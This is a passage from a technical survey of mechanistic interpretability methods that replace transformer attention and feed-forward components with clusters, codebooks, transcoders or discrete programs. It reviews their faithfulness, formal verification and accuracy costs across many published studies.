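In the same experiment, a few one-layer models judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the invalid ones and the models were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. A simplified model could omit such a mechanism and still pass every test on familiar data.

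### Replacement networks in large models

No published study appears to have repeated the clustering test on a large language model. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found groups of directions with recognisable meanings in the queries and keys of large models, and used them to attribute attention scores to features. These findings don't establish whether a model restricted to those directions would behave the same on new inputs.

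Much of the recent work on faithfulness concerns other parts of the transformer. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward network using only a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector inside the model under the same constraint. Like clustering, both replace something dense with something easier to read, which raises the question of whether the replacement is faithful to the original. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They point out that the original may still contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the replacement.

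*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example small enough to check. The original network computed the absolute value of each input number separately. Olah trained a transcoder on data in which one particular input made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder developed a feature just for that input, although the original network had no such feature. Penalising differences between the two networks' derivatives, which measure how outputs respond to small changes in inputs, largely removed the feature. A clustered head could never match the original head's derivatives. Its own are zero, because small changes don't affect its attention pattern as long as every key and query stays in its cluster.

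Transcoders that write to several later layers can also misrepresent how many steps a computation takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which they represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, while still matching the model's behaviour.

A close match on one layer also doesn't guarantee that the whole model will behave like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely a substitute layer matches the original layer's output, from replacement, which is how closely the whole model matches the original once the substitute is in place. Transcoders fell between two variants built from the model's own neurons on reconstruction, but were substantially worse than every such variant on replacement. For a clustered head, Jensen-Shannon divergence similarly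 measures the match at the head, and the same-prediction rate measures the match at the model's output.

### Checking a replacement formally

Testing on samples can miss the inputs where an explanation fails. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that even small perturbations can make a circuit unfaithful, and uses neural network verification to find circuits with guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs.

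Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, brought such guarantees to replacement networks for language models. They first showed how easily the interpretation changes. In one example, paraphrasing a sentence changed the active features from ones about culturing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, this overlap averaged 0.37 when one word was replaced with a synonym and 0.13 when another model rephrased the sentence. For GPT-2's transcoders, the averages were higher, at 0.79 and 0.54.

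Ladner and Althoff then asked for a number $\delta$ such that, for every input $H$ in a continuous region around a sentence,

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(H) - \mathrm{TC}(H) \rVert_\infty \le \delta,$$

where MLP is the feed-forward network, TC is the transcoder, and the left side is the largest error in any coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the original vector takes the place of the feed-forward network's output. Training the replacement with this guarantee in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90% for an autoencoder in GPT-2's sixth layer. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive. Part of the instability belongs to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. The guarantees also cover one layer at a time and don't yet combine into one for the whole model.

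*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to replacing an attention head with a table. Somani first searched a model the size of GPT-2 for small circuits that decide whether to close a square or a curly bracket. A circuit that was exact on the 256 prompts used to find it got 247 of 256 new prompts right. Selecting the circuit on 512 prompts raised this to 255 of 256. Only a circuit that included all 144 heads was exact on a final set of 512.

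For closing quotation marks, Somani instead replaced a head's queries and keys with a short program based on token identities and positions, then adjusted how the head read and wrote its content. The resulting circuit was provably correct on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. The proof also covered small disturbances to the vector from which the model computes its output. If $m$ is the lead of the correct token $y$ over a rival $t$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the vectors that produce their scores, then changing every coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$ cannot reverse the choice when

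$$m > \varepsilon \lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1,$$

where the right side adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates. The same condition could show when a clustered head's error is too small to change a prediction. Somani's guarantee applies to the modified model and the listed prompts. Outside that list, a solver found an input on which the circuit fails.

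## Training transformers to use discrete codes

Clustering loses accuracy because the centroids arrive after training, when the network already depends on differences that they erase. The alternative is to restrict the network to a finite set of vectors while it is still learning. It can then adapt to the restriction, and the codes are part of the computation instead of an approximation to it. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, did this to existing language models. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained small transformers that convert into Python code. (Dan Friedman later led the 2024 clustering tests.)

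### Outputs made of codes

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks, usually of 10,000 codes each, into a trained transformer and then train it further. When a component produces an output $a$, its codebook compares $a$ with every code $c_i$ by cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert},$$

and replaces $a$ with the sum of the $k$ most similar codes,

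$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen codes. Each chosen code counts in full and the others not at all. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), and the output is (3, 1). The similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so the rest of the network receives (1, 0) if $k = 1$ and (3, 2) if $k = 2$. An output of (30, 10) would give the same results, because cosine similarity ignores length.

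The codes replace the outputs of attention heads, feed-forward networks, or both, but not the keys and queries. A codebook on a head therefore limits what the head can pass on, while its attention weights still come from an ordinary softmax. If every component has a codebook, keys and queries have finitely many possible values, because the network computes them from a token's vector plus codes, but there are too many values for a readable table of cases. In a model with four layers, four heads per layer and one code per component, the vector entering the last layer combines a token with fifteen codes, which allows $10^{60}$ combinations per token.

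Choosing codes interferes with training. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A small change in $a$ usually leaves the same codes selected, so the true derivative is zero and the layers below get no guidance. The straight-through gradient avoids this by treating the codebook, during the backward calculation only, as if it had passed its input on unchanged:

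$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;\text{is set to}\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat a}.$$

The gradient also updates the chosen codes but leaves the others unchanged. This training method relies on a deliberate approximation, which is more reasonable the closer $\hat a$ is to $a$. Tamkin and colleagues used it to train networks of up to 24 layers.

The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}(\hat a, \mathrm{sg}(a)), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

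$L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ penalises poor predictions of the next token. The mean squared error (MSE) term pulls the chosen codes towards the output they replace. Without it, the codes tended to grow longer, because their length has no effect on which ones the codebook selects. The stop-gradient, sg, lets this term update the codes but not the network's own outputs. Tamkin and colleagues found this restriction necessary to protect the model's abilities.

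### A machine with a hundred states

Tamkin and colleagues created a task with known answers using a machine with 100 states, each leading to ten randomly chosen states with equal probability. A four-layer transformer read random walks through the machine one digit at a time, so that states 18, 00 and 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. State accuracy is the share of the model's generated transitions that the machine allows. Random guessing would score about 10%.

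| Components with codebooks | Codes at a time ($k$) | State accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77 |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.39 |
| Heads and feed-forward networks | 1 | 63.65 |
| Heads and feed-forward networks | 4 | 76.32 |
| Heads and feed-forward networks | 16 | 91.53 |
| Heads and feed-forward networks | 128 | 95.82 |

Restricting only the attention heads to codes barely hurt performance, but the feed-forward networks could still pass on continuous vectors. When both had codebooks, the model needed 128 active codes at a time to perform within a point of the original. That is one active code for each of the 128 numbers in the vector being replaced.

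Tamkin and colleagues looked most closely at the model with $k = 1$ throughout, which breaks the machine's rules in more than a third of its transitions. In its last three feed-forward layers, many codes each became active on the second digit of one particular state. Their average precision was 97.1%, meaning that when such a code was active, its state was nearly always present. The best single neurons, with thresholds set to catch the same share of cases, averaged 70.5%. Each of these layers has to distinguish 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it with only 128 neurons, so there are too few neurons to assign one to each combination.

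To test whether the network uses the codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the code for the current state with the code for another state and let the model continue. When they did this in the feed-forward layers together, the predictions shifted almost entirely to those that fit the other state. Replacing the code in only one feed-forward layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect.

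In later layers, several states often shared a code, and those states tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. Jacobsson had wanted quantisers of recurrent networks to group states by function in roughly this way.

### Codes in language models

Results on real text were more mixed. Tamkin and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters (learned numbers) on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset, with and without codebooks.

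| Model | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 50.52 |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 46.68 |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 48.44 |
| 410M, 100 codes per feed-forward network | 42.47 |
| 410M, feed-forward outputs split into 16 parts, 64 codes each | 48.46 |
| 160M, no codebooks | 46.75 |

Using eight codes per head thus lowers accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. The better feed-forward result again requires 1,024 active codes, as many as there are numbers in the vector.

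Many codes had recognisable subjects, such as months after a preposition or names beginning with B. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned it from 7.5% to 95%. But these labels are less exact than those for the state codes. In a small model of children's stories, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at neighbouring positions. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose eight codes from 10,000, so an investigator has to read codes one at a time and assume that a sum of them means what its parts suggest.

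### Attention as a lookup

Transformer Programs make keys and queries discrete. Each position carries a list of named variables, such as its token and its position number, and each variable takes one of $K$ values. Each component adds a new variable to the list without changing the old ones. An attention head learns which variables to use as its query, key and value. It also learns a predicate, a $K \times K$ table with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so each query value matches exactly one key value. This table is like the one clustering produces, with the scores reduced to 0 or 1, except that the head actually computes its attention from it.

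The head then attends only to the nearest matching position and copies the value there. If nothing matches, it attends to the start of the sequence. The preference for the nearest match is built in, unlike in the clustered bracket model. Other heads count matches instead of copying, and the feed-forward networks are lookup tables with two inputs.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen illustrate this with sequences such as a1b2b2a, where the model has to output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier. The first head copies the previous token, so the position holding 1 also records an "a". The second head matches the final "a" with the nearest position that records an "a" and copies that position's token, 1. The learned program made no errors on held-out sequences.

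Training again has to get past choices that have no useful derivative. For each choice, the model learns a preference $\phi_i$ for every option $i$ and mixes the options with weights

$$p_i = \frac{e^{(\phi_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\phi_j + g_j)/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is called the temperature. At a high temperature, a head can read a blend of several variables. As $\tau$ falls from 3 to 0.01 during training, nearly all the weight moves to one option. At the end, the method keeps the preferred option for each choice and writes the result as Python, with if-statements for the predicates. The code computes exactly what the discrete network computes.

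On inputs of up to eight tokens, the programs got 99.8% of output tokens right when sorting or reversing a sequence, but only 75.7% when listing tokens by frequency. On a real-text task, recognising names in news articles, a program had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. When classifying text by sentiment or subjectivity, the programs did about as well as standard transformers, but so did a method that ignores word order, so those two tasks are a weak test of attention.

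The main problem was scale. When Friedman, Wettig and Chen doubled the vocabulary size and the maximum length to sixteen, the programs fell more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers in the hardest case. This seems to be more because training struggled to find good choices than because the programs lacked expressive power. Two layers with one head each are enough to reverse a sequence of any length, yet training from random starts reached only about 24% accuracy at length sixteen. When they set the heads' choices and the feed-forward network's inputs by hand, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When training had to find only the variables that the second head reads, accuracy was between 14% and 20%.

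### Readable code that nobody fully understands

A later audit shows how much the exact code helps. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 baseline models on nine small tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was correct. Under this stricter scoring, accuracy fell from 82.89% to 16.45% for the selected frequency-ranking program and from 75.12% to 2.73% for the addition program.

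Converting soft choices to discrete ones also sharply reduced accuracy. Partway through one training run on addition, the soft model got 90.50% of answers right, but the program extracted at that point got 14.16%. Clustering a finished network causes a similar loss, but here people go on to use the program itself, so an ordinary accuracy test reveals the loss.

In one case the code led directly to a repair. A program that counts how often each value occurs made no errors on its test sample but returned six when given seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed a seven. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, and all five then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. Testing every input, which is possible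 for any small network, would also have found the error, but the code revealed its cause as well.

The frequency-ranking program was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it listed 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. One head had correctly counted four 4s, but the final step, which adds up weighted evidence for each answer, used that count to lower the score of 3 by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4. This put 4 ahead of 3, which had been narrowly leading. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could explain this mistake but did not recover the overall method of the program, which has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned heads and feed-forward components. Friedman, Wettig and Chen had already acknowledged that larger programs might be readable only piece by piece.

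### An exact account of a different network

A transformer trained to use discrete codes computes with the codes directly, so there is no separate clustered copy that could behave differently from the original network. Even on an unusual input, the network has to use one of its existing codes. A person's label for that code can still be wrong for the input, because the label is based on examples in which the code was active.

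The explanation covers only the retrained network, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, and their experiments suggest that retraining changes a good deal. They froze the original network and fitted only the codes for its attention heads, using just the reconstruction term, which with $k = 1$ would be close to clustering. State accuracy on the hundred-state machine was 43.44%, compared with 96.39% when the network could adapt. Training the frozen network's codes to predict the next token instead raised accuracy to 58.48%. On WikiText the two frozen versions scored 28% and 31%, compared with about 46% for the adapted network. Tamkin and colleagues did not tune every version thoroughly, so the gaps may be somewhat too large. Still, the adapted network evidently does well because its other weights have changed to suit the codes.

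Even similar accuracy wouldn't show that the two networks work alike, as Wen and colleagues' bracket models illustrate. Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained model, which probably preserves more of its methods than training a Transformer Program from scratch, but how much more is unknown. This doesn't matter to someone willing to use the discrete model in place of the original, but it is a nearly fatal objection for someone investigating a model already in use.

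Other researchers have therefore left the original network unchanged. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a vector quantiser, its codebook initialised with k-means, to look for discrete concepts across a language model's layers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from ordinary small transformers. It succeeds mostly with models that also handle longer inputs than those they were trained on. Both approaches raise the question of faithfulness again. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs.

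### The cost in 2026

Attempts to improve Transformer Programs have not yet brought them to large language models. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to narrow the gap in performance. When Lee, Oozeer and Quirke implemented the paper's changes for frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.78% to 64.98%, though their implementation may differ from the original. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, let the variables be ordinary numbers and fit short formulas to the feed-forward components after training. The resulting programs were perfect on most of their whole-number tasks, but got 98% on balanced parentheses and 67% on division by three. Fitting formulas adds another approximation, so the code is no longer guaranteed to match the network. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives up expressive power for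 interpretability.

Language models with built-in sparse features have grown larger. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) presents the ParityTransformer as a more efficient relative of Codebook Features. Before each feed-forward network, the model reduces the vector to a few features from a very large fixed dictionary. It computes each feature's direction from its index number, so it doesn't need to store or load the dictionary. The features vary in strength, so they are not pure on-or-off codes.

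Mack and colleagues estimate that a codebook model needs 8 to 14 times as much training as an ordinary transformer to reach the same level of ability. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 6.7 times as much text, and each token took about 1.2 times as long. A plain lookup of the kind Tamkin and colleagues used would have taken about three times as long per token. Codebooks also slow a model down after training. The codebook model with 410 million parameters generated text at about half the normal speed, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

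*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026), from the company Guide Labs, gives a much lower estimate of the performance lost to interpretability. It describes Steerling-8B, a model trained to tie its outputs to concepts that people can understand, and reports that it competes with open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Mack and colleagues isolated the restriction's effect by comparing versions of one architecture on matched settings. Steerling-8B differs from other developers' models in more than interpretability, so other improvements in its training could hide a loss. The result is also evidence about interpretable training in general, not discrete codes specifically.

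Attention has benefited least from this growth. In early experiments, Mack and colleagues placed their bottleneck before the attention heads, where it would have restricted the vectors from which keys and queries are computed. The model predicted text about as well, but its features were harder to interpret, so they used the bottleneck only for the feed-forward networks.

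## What quantised keys cost in language models built for speed

Engineers have quantised the attention keys of language models with more than a billion parameters to make the models faster. An ordinary head compares every query with every key, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. A text of 32,000 tokens needs about half a billion comparisons per head, even if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If every key is one of 512 codes in a codebook, each query needs only 512 scores, or about 16 million for the whole text.

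The designers of these systems did not intend them as explanations and mostly did not try to name the codes. But they clustered keys or queries throughout whole models, whereas Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time in small models. The results from these systems are therefore the best evidence of how much clustering degrades larger models.

### Clustering the queries

*Fast Transformers with Clustered Attention* (Vyas, Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2020) groups the queries of each input into clusters and calculates attention once per cluster, for the centroid. Every query in the cluster gets the centroid's attention pattern, while the keys stay exact. If a query lies within $\varepsilon$ of its centroid, this changes its attention pattern by at most $\varepsilon \lVert K \rVert$, where $\lVert K \rVert$ is the most that the matrix of keys can stretch a vector.

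The test used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that other researchers had already trained, with 25 query clusters. Inputs had up to 384 tokens for question answering and up to 128 for the other tasks. A second version of the method corrects the clusters' attention patterns by calculating each query's own scores for the 32 keys its cluster attends to most.

| Task | Original | 25 clusters | 25 clusters with correction |
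|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment (accuracy) | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.947 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (accuracy) | 0.880 | 0.794 | 0.880 |
| Recognising paraphrases (accuracy) | 0.868 | 0.436 | 0.873 |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1) | 0.904 | 0.006 | 0.876 |

Sentiment classification is a weak test of attention, as it was for Transformer Programs. Question answering requires the model to mark the exact words where an answer begins and ends, which is hard when a head gives identical results to all the queries in a cluster. The correction works because a few keys with high scores cause most of the error.

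In a speech recogniser, Vyas and colleagues compared clustering after training with clustering during it. The original model got 5.14% of speech sounds wrong. With clustering imposed after training, it got 44.88% wrong with 100 query clusters and 21.76% with 200. A model trained with 100 clusters from the start got 7.06% wrong. When they switched that model to ordinary attention, its error rate was still 7.10%, so it had evidently learned to do without the distinctions that clustering erases. Tamkin and colleagues' frozen and adapted codebooks differed in the same way.

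Part of the loss may come from how Vyas and colleagues clustered the queries. To save time, they converted each query to a short string of bits and clustered the strings. K-means on the full vectors might have reduced the loss.

### Attention as counts and averages

Lingle (2023), in *Transformer-VQ*, quantises the keys instead, with a codebook that the model learns during training. Keys that share a code get the same score from any query, so the head can handle them together. Suppose the codes are $c_1, \ldots, c_S$, that $N_s$ of the keys so far have code $s$, and that the values at those positions have the mean $\bar v_s$. Collecting the terms for each code gives

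$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot \hat k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot \hat k_j}} = \frac{\sum_s N_s\, e^{q \cdot c_s}\, \bar v_s}{\sum_s N_s\, e^{q \cdot c_s}}.$$

Since $N e^{a} = e^{a + \log N}$, the counts can move into the exponent. With the codes as the rows of a matrix $C$, the mean values as the rows of $\bar V$, and the counts in a vector $N$, the head's output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}(q\,C^T + \log N)\,\bar V.$$

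This is ordinary attention over $S$ codes instead of all the earlier tokens, with extra weight on codes that have occurred often. The two sides are exactly equal, so any loss comes from quantising the keys.

In the example with three keys, the query (2, 0) scores the merged pair at 1.8 and the third key at −2. The pair's count of two adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, raising its score to 2.49. Softmax then gives the pair a weight of 0.989 and the third key 0.011, as before. If the values at the three positions are the single numbers 10, 0 and 0, the original head outputs 5.92. The quantised head outputs 4.94 because it can use only the pair's mean value, 5. If the first two values were both 10, both heads would output 9.89.

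For a case analysis, this identity adds to the table of scores the number of keys in each cluster, which also affects the attention weights, and each cluster's mean value, which is what the head moves. If the queries are quantised too, the table, the counts and the mean values determine the head's output exactly. Lingle leaves the queries continuous, so the table for Transformer-VQ has a finite number of columns, one for each key cluster, but an unlimited number of possible rows.

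The counts and means also form a state that the head can carry forward. When a token arrives with code $s$ and value $v$, the head updates

$$N_s \to N_s + 1, \qquad \bar v_s \to \bar v_s + \frac{v - \bar v_s}{N_s + 1},$$

where $N_s$ on the right is the old count. It needs no other record of earlier tokens, much like a recurrent network. Ordinary transformers lack a state of fixed size, which was the main obstacle to extracting automata from them.

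This state doesn't make the head a finite automaton, because the counts can grow without limit. For example, the first head in Yao and colleagues' handwritten bracket algorithm attends equally to every position, so it needs only one code. The count times the mean value is the current depth, which has no upper limit in the full Dyck language. Lingle also keeps the tokens in the current and previous blocks of text separate, so that their positions can affect their scores, and puts only older tokens into the counts and means.

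### Choosing codes by the scores they give

Transformer-VQ assigns each key to the nearest code, although a head ranks keys by dot product. Lingle gives conditions under which this is the best choice. If the queries are spread evenly in all directions, the average of $q\,q^T$ is a multiple $\sigma^2$ of the identity matrix, and the average squared error in the score is

$$\sigma^2 \lVert k - \hat k \rVert^2.$$

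The nearest code then gives the smallest error, and the best codebook is the one that minimises the k-means objective. This also requires the queries to be independent of the keys. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in a trained head, because its queries and keys come from the same text and have adapted to each other.

Nordenram and Dittmann (2026), in *ClusterAttention*, point out that queries often occupy only part of their vector space. Two keys can then be far apart and still get the same score from every query. They therefore measure the distance between keys by the scores they receive from the $n$ queries in the current input:

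$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i \cdot k_1 - q_i \cdot k_2)^2 = (k_1 - k_2)^T\, \frac{Q^T Q}{n}\, (k_1 - k_2).$$

This is the average squared difference between the two keys' scores. In practice, they find a matrix $R$ with $R^T R = Q^T Q / n$, multiply every key by $R$, and cluster the results by ordinary distance.

In the three-key example, clustering by ordinary distance groups (1, 0.2) with (0.8, −0.2) and leaves (−1, 0) in its own cluster. But if every query were (0, 5), the first two keys' scores would differ by 2, and the third key's score would differ from each of theirs by only 1. Clustering by the new distance would therefore group the third key with one of the others, although it lies far from both.

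For queries, Nordenram and Dittmann subtract the average key from every key before calculating distances, so that adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't affect the distance.

In ClusterAttention, each cluster of queries attends to the individual keys in its highest-scoring key clusters. Every other key cluster contributes only its mean key and mean value, weighted by its size. On TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, attending to individual keys in 10% of the key clusters preserved at least 99% of the original accuracy on all six large datasets tested, and the model processed the training data 2.6 to 7.8 times as fast. In a separate test on an image model, DINOv2, the new distances improved the balance of speed and accuracy in almost every setting. Neither is a language model, and a language model also has to prevent tokens from attending to later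 ones, which ClusterAttention doesn't do.

Nordenram and Dittmann also separate two errors that arise when a cluster's mean replaces its members. First, the cluster gets too little weight, as the merged pair did by a tiny amount in the three-key example. Second, the keys in a cluster that should get more weight may have different values from the rest. In limited tests on DINOv2, the second error was about ten times as large as the first. It also accounts for nearly all of the drop from 5.92 to 4.94 in the three-key example.

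### Good average predictions, poor recall

Transformer-VQ loses little when judged by how well it predicts ordinary text. Lingle trained models to predict Wikipedia text one byte at a time, using codebooks of 256, 512 or 1,024 codes. They encoded held-out text at 1.010, 1.005 and 1.000 bits per byte respectively (lower is better), so each doubling of the codebook gained about half a percent. A larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters and 512 codes, reached a perplexity of 26.6 on a collection of old books, where the best published result was 26.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing from.

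The published models differ from Transformer-VQ in more than their keys, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of quantisation on performance. Average prediction scores also depend little on distant text. When Lingle removed the counts and mean values, leaving the model only the current and previous blocks, the Wikipedia result with 256 codes worsened only from 1.010 to 1.026. A codebook could therefore lose detail about many distant tokens without much effect on such a score.

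*Online Vector Quantized Attention* (Alonso, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports a more demanding test on two kinds of small model, each with about 80 million parameters and eight layers. In both kinds, layers that attend to the last 128 tokens alternate with layers that attend to the whole text. The only difference is that one kind quantises the keys in the whole-text layers.

The text is a long list of pairs, each with an eight-token label and an eight-token entry. At the end, six labels appear again, and the model has to reproduce their entries. Alonso and colleagues trained the models on lists of 500 to 4,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The unquantised model was perfect up to 4,000 tokens and nearly perfect up to 48,000. With codebooks of about 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 codes, the quantised model began to fail before 4,000 tokens and got much worse beyond that. The larger codebooks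 helped less and less.

A codebook of 3,000 codes is too small for a list of 4,000 tokens, even though the list holds only about 200 pairs, because every token has a key and the codebook has to serve all possible lists. If codes were assigned to the 4,000 tokens at random, about three quarters of the tokens would share a code with at least one other. A head can retrieve only the average value of the tokens that share a code. Several heads with different codebooks can separate some of these tokens, but the task allows no approximate answers.

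The small benefit of larger codebooks is also unsurprising. If keys fill a space of $d$ dimensions evenly, the typical distance from a key to the nearest of $S$ codes is proportional to $S^{-1/d}$. For $d = 20$, tripling the codebook shortens that distance by only about 5%.

Since the models differ only in their keys, Alonso and colleagues attribute the failure to quantisation error. That error may do some of its harm during training, when the quantised model relies on approximate gradients. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that training can limit recall in another fast design, which also stores earlier text in a memory of fixed size. After standard language-model training, a representative model could not copy reliably from its context, but further training on copying enabled it to reproduce long passages. Poor recall therefore doesn't prove that a memory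 is too small. Training is a less convincing explanation for the quantised model, though, because Alonso and colleagues trained it on the recall task itself. They also let it learn without quantisation for the first few thousand steps and used recent methods to keep every code in use.

Friedman and colleagues used only SVD to simplify the name-copying head in their Java models. In the recall test, clustering keys also damaged this kind of exact retrieval, even with thousands of codes and a network that had adapted to them.

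### Codebooks built from the current input

Alonso and colleagues recovered most of the lost recall by building the codebook afresh for each input. The model reads 128 tokens at a time and keeps their keys exact while it processes them. It then makes new centroids from the keys that are least similar to any existing centroid, and merges each remaining key and its value into the nearest one as a running average. After $t$ tokens, the number of centroids is

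$$N_t = \frac{tN}{t + N},$$

where $N$ is the maximum. The codebook grows quickly at first and then levels off. Because the centroids are averages of real keys, training can use their true gradients.

They trained one such model with a maximum of 2,000 centroids, then raised the maximum at test time without further training. At similar codebook sizes, it recalled more than the model with fixed codes. With a maximum of 16,000 centroids, it nearly matched the unquantised model on lists of 64,000 tokens, where the formula gives 12,800 centroids, or one for every five tokens. In a harder version of the task, each label appears four times with different entries, which the model must return in order. On this version, the model was nearly perfect up to 16,000 tokens but fell behind on longer lists.

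Centroids built from the input also worked better than fixed codes for learning from examples. Alonso and colleagues put inputs and outputs of simple functions in the text and had the models predict further outputs. The model with fixed codes struggled to learn even one function, while the model with 4,000 centroids built from the input matched the unquantised model on up to 128. The largest model in any of these experiments had 480 million parameters, so the recovery may not be as good in a large language model.

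Nor does the recovery help much with explanation, because the codebook changes with every input and 12,800 centroids are far too many to read.

### Mixed clusters in a large model

*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* reports results for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on prompts of 512,000 tokens. The method clusters keys into blocks of about 2,000 tokens. Each query uses the blocks' centroids to select blocks, then attends to the original keys inside them. This should distort attention less than replacing the keys with centroids, because the centroids affect only which keys a query can reach.

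The researchers compared centroids fitted to each prompt with centroids fitted once and reused. In two of their tests, the model must find one item, either a long identifier or a number, among many similar ones. In a third, it answers questions about ordinary text.

| Centroids fitted on | Finding identifiers (%) | Finding numbers (%) | Answering questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 96.0 | 99.0 | 56.0 |
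| Each prompt | 92.7 | 95.0 | 57.0 |
| General text | 1.0 | 12.0 | 51.0 |
| Examples of the test tasks | 91.0 | 90.0 | 55.0 |

Centroids from general text almost completely prevented the model from finding identifiers, but they lowered its score on ordinary questions by only five points. The last row includes some of the test prompts, so it doesn't measure performance on new data, but it does show that a fixed set of centroids can work if it comes from suitable text. This supports one of Friedman and colleagues' explanations for their gaps, that the sample used for clustering was too narrow.

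Keys near a cluster's centroid also had more in common than those farther away. In one cluster, the keys nearest the centroid came from words about the environment in widely separated passages, but more distant keys came from text about medicine, history and mathematics. In another, the ten nearest were all negative adjectives, such as "troubled", "weary" and "ashamed", while the farthest included other tokens from the same lines. About 70% of the clusters from two identifier prompts, and about 90% of those from two long conversations, had no single token that made up more than half of the cluster.

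The different words in a cluster can still share a meaning, as the adjectives do, so these percentages don't mean that most clusters are meaningless. But labelling clusters by their most typical members would make them look more uniform than they are. HeadLens makes this mistake easy because it displays only the most frequent words in each cluster.

Mixed clusters also limit what a query can select. For the identifier task, the researchers let each query read a sixteenth of the prompt and measured how much of its original attention that portion had received. Selecting the individual tokens with the most attention captured 91.9%. Selecting whole clusters, ranked by the attention they actually received, captured 80.5%, and ranking them by their centroids instead captured 76.9%. Most of the drop from 91.9% to 76.9% therefore occurred because clusters combined tokens the query needed with tokens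 it didn't, and the rest came from ranking clusters by their centroids.

Smaller clusters separate such tokens better. When each query could read only about 8,000 tokens, reducing the average cluster from 2,048 tokens to 512 raised accuracy on the identifier task from 58% to 82%. This also quadrupled the number of clusters for each set of keys, from 256 to about 1,000.

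## Rules and overlapping features as alternatives to clusters

Smaller clusters separate keys that a large cluster mixes, but the number of clusters can grow too large. A key may have several properties, yet it gets only one cluster label, so each combination of properties needs its own cluster. In the earlier bracket language, an opening bracket has one of 20 types and one of 10 depths. Covering every combination takes 200 clusters, while describing type and depth separately takes only 30 features. Each further property multiplies the number of clusters but only adds to the number of features.

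The table of cases shrinks too, provided the vectors are built by addition. Suppose a query is the sum of a vector $a_d$ for its depth and a vector $b_t$ for its type, and a key is likewise the sum of $a'_{d'}$ and $b'_{t'}$. Then

$$q \cdot k = a_d \cdot a'_{d'} + a_d \cdot b'_{t'} + b_t \cdot a'_{d'} + b_t \cdot b'_{t'}.$$

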